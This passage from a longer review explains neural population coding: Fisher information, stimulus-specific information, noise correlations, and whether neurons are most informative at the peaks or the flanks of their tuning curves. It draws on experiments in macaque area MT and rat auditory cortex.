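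An animal has many neurons with different preferred stimuli, so any stimulus lies at the peak of some curves and on the flanks of others. Seung and Sompolinsky (1993), in *Simple models for reading neuronal population codes*, studied simple networks that read a direction from the noisy responses of such a population. They compared each network with the maximum likelihood procedure, which picks the stimulus that makes the observed responses most probable. With independent Poisson noise, the population's Fisher information is

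J(s) = Σ fₐ′(s)²/fₐ(s),

where a runs over the neurons. Suppose there is one neuron with the example tuning curve for every degree of preferred orientation. The sum is then very nearly √(2π)·A/w, or 1.25 per square degree, at every orientation, and the best error is 0.9°.

| Distance between the neuron's preferred orientation and the grating | Share of the population's spikes | Share of its Fisher information |
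|---|---|---|
| less than 10° | 38% | 3% |
| 10° to 20° | 30% | 17% |
| 20° to 40° | 27% | 54% |
| more than 40° | 5% | 26% |

The neurons that respond most strongly to a grating thus contribute almost nothing to judging its exact orientation. Much of the contribution from neurons tuned furthest from that orientation depends on the absence of baseline firing. If every neuron fires one extra spike on average, the population loses a third of its information, and the share from neurons tuned more than 40° away drops to 13 per cent, because neurons that would have been silent now add noise. Yarrow, Challis and Seriès (2012), in *Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations*, note the same rapid loss at low levels of background activity.

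Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, describe how a downstream circuit could use the flanks. To decide whether a stimulus is slightly above or slightly below a reference s*, it adds up the neurons' spike counts, each multiplied by a weight

wₐ = fₐ′(s*)/fₐ(s*),

and answers "above" if the total is positive. In an evenly spread population the total needs no further correction. These weights come from the same derivative as the Fisher information, since they measure how much each spike changes the relative probability of the two answers. A neuron that prefers exactly s* has a weight of zero. Neurons on one side get positive weights and those on the other side negative ones, so the circuit compares the two sides.

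Without a baseline, the weight of a neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve grows in proportion to the distance between its preferred stimulus and s*. A distant neuron rarely fires, but a spike from it is strong evidence. With a baseline, most spikes from a distant neuron are background, so the weights rise with distance and then fall back towards zero. For neurons tuned like the example neuron, with a baseline of 1 spike, the weight is largest 35° from s*, but neurons 26° away contribute the most information because they fire more often.

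The cricket's wind-sensitive neurons show how a tuning curve's peak can appear informative when the information comes from other neurons. Pouget and colleagues modelled four of these neurons, with preferred wind directions 90° apart and tuning curves that fall to zero 90° from the peak. When the wind blew exactly along one neuron's preferred direction, every method of reading the population had zero error. The other three neurons then have a mean rate of zero, so under Poisson noise they never fire. Two of them are at the foot of their curves, where the slope is steep and the variance falls to zero, and their silence identifies the direction. In a real cricket, any background firing would introduce some error.

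Because flanks can carry more information than peaks, some neurons may have evolved to respond most to stimuli the animal never meets. Yarrow and colleagues describe a theoretical study by Harper and McAlpine (2004) of neurons sensitive to the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. To maximise Fisher information, many neurons tuned to low sound frequencies should respond most to time differences larger than the animal's head can produce, so that the flanks of their tuning curves cover the natural range. This prediction agreed with recordings from small mammals.

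### From degrees to bits

Fisher information differs from mutual information, which is information in the everyday sense of reducing uncertainty and is measured in bits. The mutual information between stimulus and response is the average, over all stimuli, of the I(s) that Rolls and colleagues calculated for faces. Brunel and Nadal (1998) showed in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and population coding* how the two measures are related in large populations.

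Before the response, the uncertainty about the stimulus is its entropy h, which is log₂180 ≈ 7.5 bits if all orientations are equally likely. Suppose the best estimate from a large population has Gaussian errors with the smallest variance the bound allows, 1/J(s). The uncertainty that remains is the entropy of this Gaussian, ½log₂(2πe/J(s)). Subtracting its average over stimuli gives

I ≈ h − ∫ p(s)·½log₂(2πe/J(s)) ds.

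For the population with one neuron per degree, J is 1.25 and the remaining uncertainty is 1.9 bits, so the responses carry about 5.6 bits, enough to tell apart roughly 49 orientations. Doubling the number of neurons doubles J but adds only half a bit, because the information from the new neurons mostly overlaps with that from the others.

Yarrow and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated populations of 4 to 256 neurons. With 50 neurons, it was within 3.5 per cent of the true mutual information even at the highest noise level in that comparison. They describe Brunel and Nadal's quantity as an upper bound on mutual information, while Wei and Stocker (2016) say that researchers generally treat it as a lower bound. Wei and Stocker found that it is an upper bound when noise is small, but recommend treating it as an approximation rather than a bound. Yarrow and colleagues' simulations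 support this recommendation. The quantity was usually slightly too high, but it fell below the true value, and even below zero, in a four-neuron population with a lot of noise and background firing.

### Should tuning be narrow or broad?

The maximum information from one neuron, 2A/(e·w²), quadruples when the tuning curve becomes half as wide. But if neurons are spread evenly along one dimension, halving the width also halves the number that respond to any given stimulus, so the population's information, √(2π)·A/w times the number of neurons per degree, only doubles.

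Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived the general rule. If neurons are tuned to D stimulus dimensions with the same width w in each, and their preferred stimuli fill the space evenly with density ρ, then the information about any one dimension is

J ∝ ρ·w^(D−2).

Let w be the tuning width and D the number of stimulus dimensions. The number of neurons responding grows as w^D, while the information each one carries shrinks as 1/w². Halving the width therefore doubles the total information when D = 1, leaves it unchanged when D = 2, and halves it when D = 3. This holds regardless of the exact shape of the tuning curve or the distribution of spikes.

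Real neurons rarely have the same breadth in every dimension. Wilke and Eurich (1999), in *What Does a Neuron Talk About?*, gave each dimension its own width wᵢ and found

Jᵢ ∝ ρ·(w₁·w₂·…·w_D)/wᵢ².

Narrowing tuning in one dimension always improves the code for that dimension and worsens it for all the others. For a population tuned to orientation and stripe width, halving the orientation tuning width doubles the information about orientation and halves the information about stripe width. Neurons encode orientation most precisely when they are narrowly tuned to orientation and broadly tuned to everything else, because the broad tuning keeps many of them active.

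This result is useful when the experimenter doesn't know all the properties a neuron responds to. The unknown widths affect every Jᵢ equally, so they cancel in a ratio, and the best possible errors for two known dimensions have the same ratio as their tuning widths. Wilke and Eurich suggest using these ratios to form hypotheses about function. For example, a class of neurons that encodes an object's location much more precisely than its shape probably helps to locate objects rather than recognise them, which could not be inferred from the neurons' optimal stimuli.

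All these rules assume that the neurons cover the stimulus space evenly. When tuning is so narrow that gaps open between neighbouring curves, some stimuli excite no neuron, and Wilke and Eurich point out that the average error then grows without limit. Broadening also has limits, because a curve that already spans the whole stimulus range can't recruit more neurons by widening. *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces* (2004) repeated the analysis for stimuli confined to a finite range and found that narrow tuning is better for two dimensions as well as one, while for three or more there is an optimal width.

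Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, argued that whether narrow or wide tuning is better depends on how the neurons' noise is correlated.

### When neurons share their noise

If one neuron in cortex happens to fire more than usual to a stimulus, others often do too. Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, note that these noise correlations tend to be positive and to be stronger between neurons with similar tuning. The information from different neurons then no longer simply adds. For a readout that takes a weighted sum of the responses, it is

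J = f′ᵀ Q⁻¹ f′,

where f′ is the list of all the neurons' slopes and Q is the matrix of variances and covariances. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* defines this linear Fisher information as one over the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate.

Suppose two neurons are equally noisy, have slopes of the same size, and have a noise correlation c. If the stimulus falls on the same flank of both tuning curves, so that their rates rise or fall together, the pair carries 2/(1 + c) times the information of one neuron. If it falls on opposite flanks, the pair carries 2/(1 − c) times as much. With c = 0.2, these factors are 1.7 and 2.5, compared with 2 for independent neurons. On the same flank, shared noise looks like a change in the stimulus. On opposite flanks, a change in the stimulus moves the rates in opposite directions, so subtracting one rate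 from the other keeps the signal and cancels the shared noise.

Correlated noise makes even a neuron at its peak useful. Its tuning curve has zero slope there, but its firing reflects noise it shares with a neuron on a flank, so a readout can use it to subtract some of that noise. If the noise correlation is c, the pair carries 1/(1 − c²) times the information of the flank neuron alone, which is 4 per cent more when c is 0.2 and 33 per cent more when c is 0.5. The claim that a neuron contributes nothing to fine judgements around its optimal stimulus is therefore strictly true only when noise is independent.

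Correlation can have a large effect in bigger populations. Suppose the 100 neurons from the worked example are all on the same flank and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Together they carry only 9.2 times the information of one neuron, and the best error is 2.4° instead of 0.74°. If half of them are on each flank, the population carries 111 times the information of one neuron, slightly more than if the neurons were independent.

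Yarrow and colleagues found the same pattern in populations that covered all directions. Correlations of equal strength between all pairs slightly improved precision. Correlations that were strongest between neurons with similar preferences reduced it, most of all when they extended over the same range of stimuli as the tuning curves. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) reviews recordings from retina and cortex in which particular correlation structures improved coding.

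Moreno-Bote and colleagues asked which correlations limit information however many neurons there are. They concluded that only one kind does, which they call differential correlations. In these, the shared noise of two neurons is proportional to the product of their slopes, so it changes the population's activity exactly as a small change in the stimulus would. If this noise is equivalent to a random shift of the stimulus with variance ε, and I₀ is the information without it, then

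1/J = 1/I₀ + ε.

Adding neurons increases I₀ and shrinks the first term but doesn't change ε. If ε is 1 square degree, this noise raises the best error of the 100 neurons from 0.74° to 1.24°. Ten thousand neurons would reach 1.003°, and no number of neurons could get below 1°. Such noise should be common, because cortical neurons receive their signals from smaller populations. As *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains, the cortex inherits the noise in those signals and can't average it away.

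The original proof covered only certain patterns of noise. According to *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, limited information and differential correlations do not always occur together, but they do when researchers record increasingly large samples from one fixed population, as they usually do in experiments.

Differential correlations are hard to measure because they are probably small and hidden among larger correlations that don't limit information. But *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* found that correlations between pairs of neurons varied with the product of the slopes of their depth tuning curves, even after controlling for firing rate and differences between recording days.

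*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* found signs of information-limiting correlations in larger populations of neurons, recorded in mice viewing moving patterns. From the Fisher information in one comparison, it estimated that an ideal observer of the recorded neurons would need two directions to differ by about 15.2° to tell them apart 80 per cent of the time. The behavioural thresholds it cites for mice range from 6.6° to 40°, but those experiments used different stimuli, and the recorded mice were not performing a task, which probably lowered the information in their responses.

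## When is the peak the most informative place?

Fisher information measures only how well small differences between stimuli can be distinguished, and it is zero at the peak however noisy the neuron is. It therefore can't show whether noise ever makes the peak more informative than the flanks. The precision it predicts can also be reached only with many neurons or little noise, a point Yarrow and Seriès credit partly to Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik's *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding: When Fisher Information Fails* (2002).

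Fisher information can fail as a guide when a neuron fires few spikes. The V1 neuron from the worked example has a width of 20° and fires 10 spikes on average to a vertical grating. If an observer counts its spikes for only a hundredth as long, the average at vertical is 0.1 spikes. Fisher information falls a hundredfold everywhere but is still highest at 28°, where the smallest error of an unbiased estimate is now 74°. Answering "vertical" every time without looking would give a typical error of 52°, so the bound is no basis for deciding which orientation the neuron encodes best.

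### Measuring what a response reveals

Information theory offers a measure that counts differences between distant stimuli as well. It starts from the entropy of the stimulus before the neuron responds, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). A response r makes some stimuli more likely and others less so, and the entropy becomes H(S|r) = −Σ p(s|r) log₂ p(s|r). DeWeese and Meister (1999) defined the specific information of the response as the difference:

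i(r) = H(S) − H(S|r).

It is high for a response that few stimuli evoke. Butts (2003) used it to define the stimulus-specific information, or SSI, of a stimulus s, which is the average specific information of the responses that s evokes:

SSI(s) = Σ p(r|s)·i(r).

The SSI averaged over all stimuli is the mutual information. The stimulus with the highest SSI is the one the neuron encodes best by this measure.

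In the very short window, the example neuron almost always fires either no spikes or one. After one spike, the probability of each orientation is proportional to the height of the tuning curve there, which gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20°. The spike lowers the entropy from 7.5 bits to 6.4, so it carries 1.1 bits. Silence carries almost no information because it is the usual outcome at every orientation. The SSI of an orientation is therefore roughly 1.1 bits times the chance that the orientation evokes a spike, which gives 0.11 bits at vertical and 0.04 at 28°. At this noise level, the SSI has the same shape as the tuning curve, so the best-encoded stimulus is the optimal stimulus.

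The SSI differs from I(s), the measure Rolls and colleagues applied to faces. Suppose 99 per cent of gratings are vertical and 1 per cent horizontal, and a neuron fires to 99 per cent of the horizontal ones and 1 per cent of the vertical ones. When it fires, the two orientations are equally likely. By I(s), the neuron's responses carry 5.5 bits about the horizontal grating, because firing is otherwise so rare. The grating's SSI is −0.9 bits, because firing leaves an observer who was nearly certain of vertical undecided. Yarrow and Seriès found negative values like this in their simulations, but noted that the response still moves the observer towards the truth. When Yarrow and colleagues simulated four neurons, by both measures the best-encoded stimulus moved from flank to peak as noise increased, but the move took more noise with I(s).

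### The same neuron at two noise levels

Solla (2006), in *How Do Neurons Look at the World?*, explains that before anyone applied the SSI to tuning curves, calculations gave conflicting answers about which stimuli a neuron was most informative about. Those based on mutual information suggested stimuli near its peak, while those based on Fisher information suggested stimuli on the flanks. Butts and Goldman showed that both answers can be right for the same neuron, depending on how noisy it is.

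Their main example was a model neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve of width 30°. With low noise, its SSI was highest 37° from the peak, a little beyond the steepest point at 30°, and had a smaller local maximum at the peak. With four times as much noise, the SSI was highest at the peak.

The specific information of each firing rate explains the change. When noise is low, an intermediate rate is informative because only a narrow range of stimuli on the flanks can evoke it. A low rate is the least informative, because any stimulus outside the tuned range could have evoked it. The most informative rates are those above the tuning curve's maximum, because they occur only when noise raises a rate that was already high. Barlow's dogma that a high rate means high certainty is therefore roughly right about the strongest responses even when noise is low, but the optimal stimulus evokes those responses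 on only some presentations.

More noise makes middling rates ambiguous, because noise could have raised them from a lower mean rate or lowered them from a higher one. Very high rates can still arise only when noise raises a lower mean rate. More noise makes these very high rates more common, and they nearly always occur in response to stimuli near the peak.

Butts and Goldman then used tuning curves and noise levels measured in real neurons. For V1 they used average values from recordings by Kang and colleagues: a width of 22°, a baseline at 16 per cent of the peak, and 39 spikes at the peak with Poisson noise. The cricket's wind-sensitive neurons have broad tuning curves that reach zero about 82° from the peak. The table compares the neurons by the standard deviation of the response at the peak, calculated from Butts and Goldman's noise formulas.

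| Neuron | Standard deviation at the peak, as a share of the peak response | Best-encoded stimulus (highest SSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Model neuron, low noise | 5% | 37° from the peak |
| Model neuron, four times the noise | 20% | the peak |
| V1, average firing rate | 16% | the peak |
| V1, three times the average rate | 9% | the steep flanks, with the peak almost as good |
| Cricket, measured noise | 10% | 67° from the peak |
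| Cricket, three times the noise | 30% | the peak |

In these examples, the best-encoded stimulus moves to the peak somewhere between 10 and 16 per cent. This range is not a general threshold, because the neurons also differ in baseline and in the shape of their tuning curves. Still, for the average V1 neuron in this sample, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak even though the neuron fired 39 spikes, a lot for a brief glance at a stimulus.

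### Adding more neurons

These results treat each neuron as the only source of information. In a population, other neurons may already provide the same information. Butts and Goldman therefore calculated a neuron's marginal SSI, which is the SSI of the whole population minus the SSI of the population without that neuron. If we build up a population by adding one neuron at a time, a neuron's own SSI is its contribution when it is added first, and its marginal SSI is its contribution when it is added last. Yarrow and colleagues note that its actual contribution lies between the two.

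Butts and Goldman applied this to the cricket's four neurons. At the measured noise level, each neuron's marginal SSI was highest near the steepest part of its tuning curve. It was low near the peak because the neighbouring neurons already carried most of the information about those wind directions. With three times the noise, marginal SSI was highest where neighbouring tuning curves cross, and it was highest at the peak only with five times the noise. The same neuron considered alone was already most informative at its peak with three times the noise. Pooling averages out some of the noise, so a neuron in a group needs more noise before its peak becomes the most informative place.

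Butts and Goldman could not analyze more than four neurons, because their method added up every possible combination of responses. Yarrow and colleagues estimated the sum from random samples, which made much larger populations feasible. Each of their neurons had a tuning curve with a width of 30° that rose 50 spikes per second above baseline.

Baseline firing had a large effect. In a group of four neurons with Poisson-like noise and no baseline, the best-encoded stimulus stayed on the flank until the counting window shrank to about 33 milliseconds. Adding a baseline of only 5 spikes per second moved it to the peak for any window shorter than about 285 milliseconds. Correlated noise mattered less. It favoured the flank when all pairs shared it equally and the peak when it was shared mainly by similarly tuned neurons.

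As the population grew, the marginal SSI approached the shape of the Fisher information. With more than about 50 neurons, the best-encoded stimulus was on the flank even in windows as short as 10 to 30 milliseconds. Yarrow and colleagues conclude that Fisher information can accurately estimate the SSI in populations of around 100 neurons, but can be misleading in those of fewer than about 50.

Butts and Goldman caution that what matters is how many neurons contribute to a particular judgement, and estimates of that number range from as few as four to more than 100. The flank is therefore not necessarily more informative in cortex, even though any patch contains far more than 50 neurons. Shared noise reduces the effective number further. Yarrow and Seriès think it likely that the cortex uses hundreds of neurons, in which case the peak would be more informative only with very short counting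 windows or very high noise. They leave open whether any brain works under those conditions. If one does, the most informative neurons in the first few milliseconds of a response would differ from those later on, and it is unknown whether the cells that receive the signals could make use of this. Solla suggests that the way the signals are read out might adjust to the noise level.

### A test in auditory cortex

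The prediction can be tested by changing the noise at a single recording site and looking for the switch. Montgomery did this with sound in *Encoding Schemes in Rat Primary Auditory Cortex*. The optimal stimulus for a neuron in this area is usually given as its best frequency, the tone that evokes the strongest response. Montgomery played brief tones at 22 frequencies and four intensities, counted spikes for 100 milliseconds after each tone, and calculated the SSI as Butts and Goldman had. Louder tones should evoke responses that stand out better from the noise, so the best-encoded frequency should move from the peak to the flanks as the volume goes up.

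At 35 of 126 sites, information about frequency seemed to be greatest away from the best frequency, mostly at the loudest setting of 80 decibels. But when Montgomery split the data from these sites in half, the effect did not appear in both halves at any site. Montgomery concluded that information about frequency is consistently greatest at the best frequency because responses in auditory cortex are very variable. Montgomery and Wehr (2010) reported the same result in *Auditory Cortical Neurons Convey Maximal Stimulus-Specific Information at Their Best Frequency*.

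Halving the data makes each estimate noisier, so the check could have missed a modest effect. Each site also picked up several neurons at once. More importantly, the experiment measured the SSI of each site alone, and the SSI's maximum moves to the peak of the tuning curve at lower noise than the marginal SSI's does. A site that is most informative at its best frequency on its own could still contribute most on the flanks as part of a large population. The recordings are good evidence that the peak can be the most informative place for real neurons taken singly, but they don't show that this is true of the auditory cortex as a whole.

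*Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* examined how reliably one can decode responses at several stages of the auditory pathway. Reliability peaked at the best frequency in the auditory nerve, but this pattern gradually disappeared at later stages. In primary auditory cortex, the area Montgomery and Wehr studied, reliability was lower inside a neuron's tuned range than outside it. This measure is not the SSI, so the finding doesn't directly contradict theirs, but it is a reason not to generalise their result to every measure of information.

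### Why two-choice tasks never show the switch

The SSI depends on the set of possible stimuli. When all orientations are equally likely, a response can reduce uncertainty through fine discrimination, which tells neighbouring stimuli apart and works best on the flanks, or through coarse discrimination, which separates stimuli near the peak from very different ones and works best with the strongest responses. Noise shifts the balance towards coarse discrimination because it ruins fine discrimination first.

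Experiments often use only two stimuli, so they test just one kind of discrimination. When Butts and Goldman gave their model neuron two directions 6° apart, the SSI was highest on the flanks, even with 16 times the noise of the low-noise case. When the two directions were opposite, the SSI was highest at the peak, regardless of noise. They argue that this is why earlier measures of how well a neuron separates two stimuli had not revealed the switch.

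The extra noise from a shorter count does not change which pair of stimuli is easiest to tell apart. The square root of a Poisson count has nearly the same variance at every rate, provided the counts are not too small, so the gap between √f(s₁) and √f(s₂) is a good guide to how easily an observer can tell s₁ from s₂. Counting for a quarter of the time halves this gap for every pair, which makes all pairs harder to tell apart.

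The same calculation gives the best place on the tuning curve for any spacing. For the example V1 neuron, the results are as follows.

| Spacing between the two gratings | Distances from the peak at which they are easiest to tell apart |
|---|---|
| 6° | 25° and 31° |
| 30° | 15° and 45° |
| 60° | 5° and 65° |
| 90° | 0° and 90° |

As the spacing grows, the nearer grating moves up the flank to the peak. Teng and Levy (2013), in *Where are the most informative neurons?*, reached the same view with a model of two competing neurons. Nearly any position from the peak out to 1.4 tuning widths was optimal for some discrimination task. For the example neuron, 1.4 widths is 28°, where Fisher information is highest. Even for fine discrimination, the best position in their model was usually further out than the steepest point. Noise that grew in proportion to the response did not move the optimum,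 but noise added at every rate moved it slightly.

Their work is a one-page conference abstract with no derivation, but it contains a useful idea for analysing recordings. In simulated data from 620 neurons whose tuning widths varied a lot, performance on a fine task was only weakly related to the distance in degrees between a neuron's preferred direction and the stimulus. The relationship became much clearer when they divided that distance by the neuron's own tuning width. The average width was 47° with a standard deviation of 27°, so the best distance for fine discrimination would be about 28° for a neuron one standard deviation narrower than average and 105° for a neuron one standard deviation broader.

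Yarrow and Seriès give a rule for where fine discrimination ends. They define flank width as the height of the tuning curve above baseline divided by its steepest slope. For a bell-shaped curve, this is about 1.65 times the tuning width, or 33° for the example neuron. In simulations of 81 neurons, the best-encoded stimulus moved from the flanks to the peak when the two choices were about one flank width apart. Adding a third or fourth choice puts some of the stimuli further apart, which makes the task more like coarse discrimination.

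### Ramps have no peak to fall back on

For a neuron with ramp tuning, it is less clear where the most informative stimuli lie when they aren't on the flank. Yarrow and Seriès simulated S-shaped curves, which rise from a baseline along a single flank and level off at a plateau. When the counting window was only 5 milliseconds, the SSI had nearly the same shape as the tuning curve, for the same reason as in the single-spike example. With somewhat longer windows, both very high and very low counts became informative, and the SSI was lowest on the flank. The neuron can then separate the plateau from the baseline but can't distinguish stimuli within either. If the plateau covers more of the stimulus range than the baseline does, a low count narrows down the stimulus more than a high one, so the neuron can be most informative about stimuli to which it hardly responds.

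With even longer windows, the best-encoded stimulus moved to the flank. The SSI there reached about 3.5 and 4.5 bits at the two longest windows that Yarrow and Seriès compared, versus about 2.5 and 3.5 bits for a peaked curve with equally steep flanks. The peaked curve's SSI is about one bit lower because the curve has two flanks, and you can't tell from a single neuron's response which one the stimulus is on.

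In populations of ramp-tuned neurons, the marginal SSI followed the tuning curve when the time window was short and the population small. As either grew, it gradually developed two maxima, one at each end of the flank, which then merged at the steepest point, as Fisher information predicts. The match to Fisher information was already close with around 100 neurons and windows of around 100 milliseconds.

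How common each stimulus is also affects which one a neuron encodes best, mainly in small or noisy populations. Yarrow and Seriès found that in these populations, the best-encoded stimulus shifted towards the more common stimuli for a peaked neuron and away from them for a ramp-tuned neuron. In large populations, how common the stimuli were had no effect.

The table brings together the results for the two kinds of tuning curve.

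| Situation | Peaked curve | S-shaped ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Two stimuli less than about one flank width apart | Flanks | Flank |
| Two stimuli further apart than that | Peak | Upper or lower end of the flank, depending on noise and population size |
| Many possible stimuli, few neurons, low noise | Flanks | Flank |
| Many possible stimuli, few neurons, high noise or a short window | Peak | Plateau or baseline, partly depending on which covers fewer stimuli |
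| Many possible stimuli, around 100 neurons or more | Flanks, unless the window is very short or the noise very high | Flank, with the same exception |

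## Do animals rely on neurons whose flanks face the stimulus?

A recording can show that the flank of a neuron's tuning curve carries information about a stimulus, but not that the animal uses it. To show that, experimenters have to find that the neuron's activity varies with the animal's judgements or, better, change the activity and see the judgements change. Most such experiments have used the middle temporal area (MT) of the macaque's visual cortex, where more than 90 per cent of neurons are tuned to the direction of motion.

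### Telling opposite directions apart

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots and report the direction of motion with an eye movement. A percentage of the dots, called the coherence, moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest jumped about at random.

Three experiments linked MT to these judgements. In the first, the group destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT with a toxin. The monkey then needed three to eight times as much coherence in the affected half of the visual field, but its performance in the other half and its ability to see faint gratings did not change. It recovered within a week. Another monkey lost all of MT on one side and had a smaller but permanent deficit, so other pathways must be able to do part of what MT does.

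In the second experiment they recorded 60 neurons in two monkeys during the task, using motion in each neuron's preferred direction and its opposite. They calculated how well an observer could do the task by comparing the neuron with an imagined partner that preferred the opposite direction. For 76 per cent of neurons, this observer needed a coherence within a factor of two of what the monkey needed.

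The third experiment is the strongest evidence that animals use these neurons. Neighbouring MT neurons prefer similar directions, so a weak current through an electrode excites a group with roughly one preference. At 30 of 62 sites, stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted them towards the direction the neurons preferred. In one penetration, stimulating two sites 250 micrometres apart with opposite preferences biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, concluded from a similar experiment that the brain treats MT activity as evidence for one direction and against the other.

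The recording and stimulation experiments used motion along the preferred axis of the neurons under study. They show that neurons tuned to the two alternatives matter, but they don't compare those neurons with ones tuned to other directions.

### What a correlation with choice can show

Britten, Newsome and colleagues, in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, made that comparison using the variation between trials with the same stimulus. When the dots' direction is hard to judge, a monkey gives different answers to the same stimulus, and a neuron fires different numbers of spikes. The group used choice probability to measure whether the two vary together. Given two trials with the same stimulus, one on which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction and one on which it chose the opposite, choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired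 more on the first. A value of 0.5 means no relationship, and 1 means that the neuron's firing predicts the choice perfectly.

Choice probability averaged about 0.55 across 299 neurons in four monkeys, which corresponds to roughly 7 per cent more spikes before choices of the preferred direction. It was individually significant in only about a quarter of the neurons. For 45 neurons, the researchers then turned the axis of motion roughly at right angles to the neuron's preferred direction, so that the two alternatives fell on opposite flanks of its tuning curve and evoked similar rates. Choice probability dropped significantly but stayed above 0.5, probably because the two responses were seldom perfectly balanced. When the monkeys judged between opposite directions, their choices were more closely related to the activity of neurons with their peak on one of the alternatives than to that of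 neurons with both alternatives on their flanks.

Choice probability is weaker evidence than stimulation because a neuron can predict a choice without influencing it. Britten and colleagues found that the correlation between firing and choice remained when every trial used exactly the same dots, so chance differences in the stimulus did not cause it. The correlation also appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant, whereas a signal fed back from the decision should grow gradually.

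Shared noise is harder to exclude. If a monkey decides by summing the responses of 100 neurons with Gaussian variability and a noise correlation of 0.2 between each pair, a neuron in that pool has a choice probability of 0.71. A neuron that shares the same noise but that the monkey ignores has a choice probability of 0.70. Noise added after the pooling would lower both values. The two kinds of neuron are easy to distinguish only if the correlations are very weak.

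### Telling nearby directions apart

In *Neural population code for fine perceptual decisions in area MT* (2005), Purushothaman and Bradley had monkeys discriminate between directions of motion that differed only slightly. According to Krug, Curnow and Parker's *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* (2016; V5 is another name for MT), the monkeys could distinguish directions 1° to 2° apart, which very few single neurons came close to doing. The population had a small but significant choice probability, with larger values in the more sensitive neurons, whose preferred directions lay well away from both alternatives, so that the stimuli fell on their flanks. Purushothaman and Bradley concluded that the monkeys pooled a large and diffuse group of neurons, including some that responded only weakly. They estimated, as quoted by Butts and Goldman, that it would take more than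 20 neurons to match the animal.

Together with the opposite-direction results, this matches what the theory of fine and coarse discrimination predicts. In the same area, with similar stimuli, the neurons most closely linked to the choice change with the spacing of the alternatives. The evidence for the fine task is less direct, however, because Purushothaman and Bradley's case rests on choice probability, while the evidence for opposite directions includes lesions and stimulation as well as correlations. A causal test can also give different results for the two kinds of task. In *Linking Neural Representation to Function in Stereoscopic Depth Perception*, Uka and DeAngelis (2006) stimulated MT in monkeys judging depth, which biased coarse judgements but had little effect on fine ones.

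When the task is to detect motion, neurons responding near their peak again matter most. Bosking and Maunsell, whose work Krug and colleagues also describe, had monkeys respond to the onset of coherent motion and measured how well each neuron's firing predicted whether the animal noticed. The link was strongest for neurons whose preferred direction was close to the motion, declined steadily as the preferred direction moved away from it, and was negative for neurons preferring the opposite direction.

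Krug and colleagues point out a confound in both studies. As a stimulus's direction shifts away from the one a neuron prefers, the neuron's firing rate and its sensitivity to the task both change, so either could explain the choice probability. To separate the two, they trained two macaques to judge which way a transparent cylinder of dots was rotating. The answer depended on binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. On half the trials the dots moved along the recorded neuron's preferred axis, and on the rest the cylinder was tilted 20° to 80° away from it, which did not change the correct answer.

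When its depth was ambiguous, the tilted cylinder evoked on average only 55 per cent of the response to the preferred cylinder. The neurons still distinguished the two rotations almost as well, with an average disparity threshold of 0.021° compared with 0.018°, not a significant difference. Choice probability was also similar (0.62 and 0.64). It was unrelated to firing rate (correlation −0.04) but was higher in neurons with lower thresholds. Some neurons' responses were related to the animal's choices only with the less effective stimulus. One neuron had a choice probability of 0.92 for the tilted cylinder and 0.44, not significantly different from chance, for the preferred one.

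The flanks in this experiment are of a different kind, because the stimulus was off the neuron's peak in a dimension that the monkey could ignore. The experiment is also correlational, and the relationship with threshold was significant in only one of the two monkeys. But it weakens the idea that a neuron takes part in a judgement because the stimulus drives it strongly. *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area*, a 2022 study of how macaques separate overlapping patterns, is consistent with this. The MT neurons whose activity correlated most closely with what the animals perceived were those whose preferred direction made them most sensitive to the task.

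### One readout for every task

It might seem that the brain has to pick out different neurons for each task. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006), in *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, proposed a decoder that needs no such selection. Its goal is to calculate how likely each possible stimulus is, given the spikes. If neuron i fires nᵢ spikes, its mean response to stimulus θ is fᵢ(θ), and the noise is independent and Poisson, then

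log L(θ) = Σ nᵢ log fᵢ(θ) − Σ fᵢ(θ) − Σ log nᵢ!.

The last term doesn't depend on the stimulus. The middle term doesn't either if the tuning curves cover the range evenly, because they then add up to a constant. The remaining term is a sum of the neurons' spike counts, each weighted by the logarithm of that neuron's tuning curve. A single layer of connections could compute it.

For a bell-shaped curve on a circle of directions, fᵢ(θ) = A·exp(k[cos(θ − θᵢ) − 1]), where θᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction and k sets the sharpness, the weight is k·cos(θ − θᵢ) plus a constant. To choose between directions θ₁ and θ₂, the decoder subtracts one log likelihood from the other:

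log L(θ₁) − log L(θ₂) = k Σ nᵢ[cos(θ₁ − θᵢ) − cos(θ₂ − θᵢ)].

Let Δ be the angle between the alternatives and φᵢ the distance of the neuron's preferred direction from the boundary halfway between them, positive on the side of θ₁. The expression then simplifies to

2k·sin(Δ/2)·Σ nᵢ sin φᵢ.

The pattern of weights, sin φᵢ, is the same for every spacing, and only the overall scale depends on Δ. That scale is about ten times smaller for directions 12° apart than for opposite ones. The tasks differ in which neurons are firing. In the opposite-direction task, the stimulus is 90° from the boundary, so the neurons that prefer it fire most and also have the largest weights. In the fine task, the stimulus is almost on the boundary, so neurons with the stimulus on their flanks contribute most, as in the readout that Pouget and colleagues describe. If k = 2, which gives a tuning curve that falls to half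 its height 49° from the peak, the product of firing rate and weight is largest for neurons that prefer directions 39° from the boundary.

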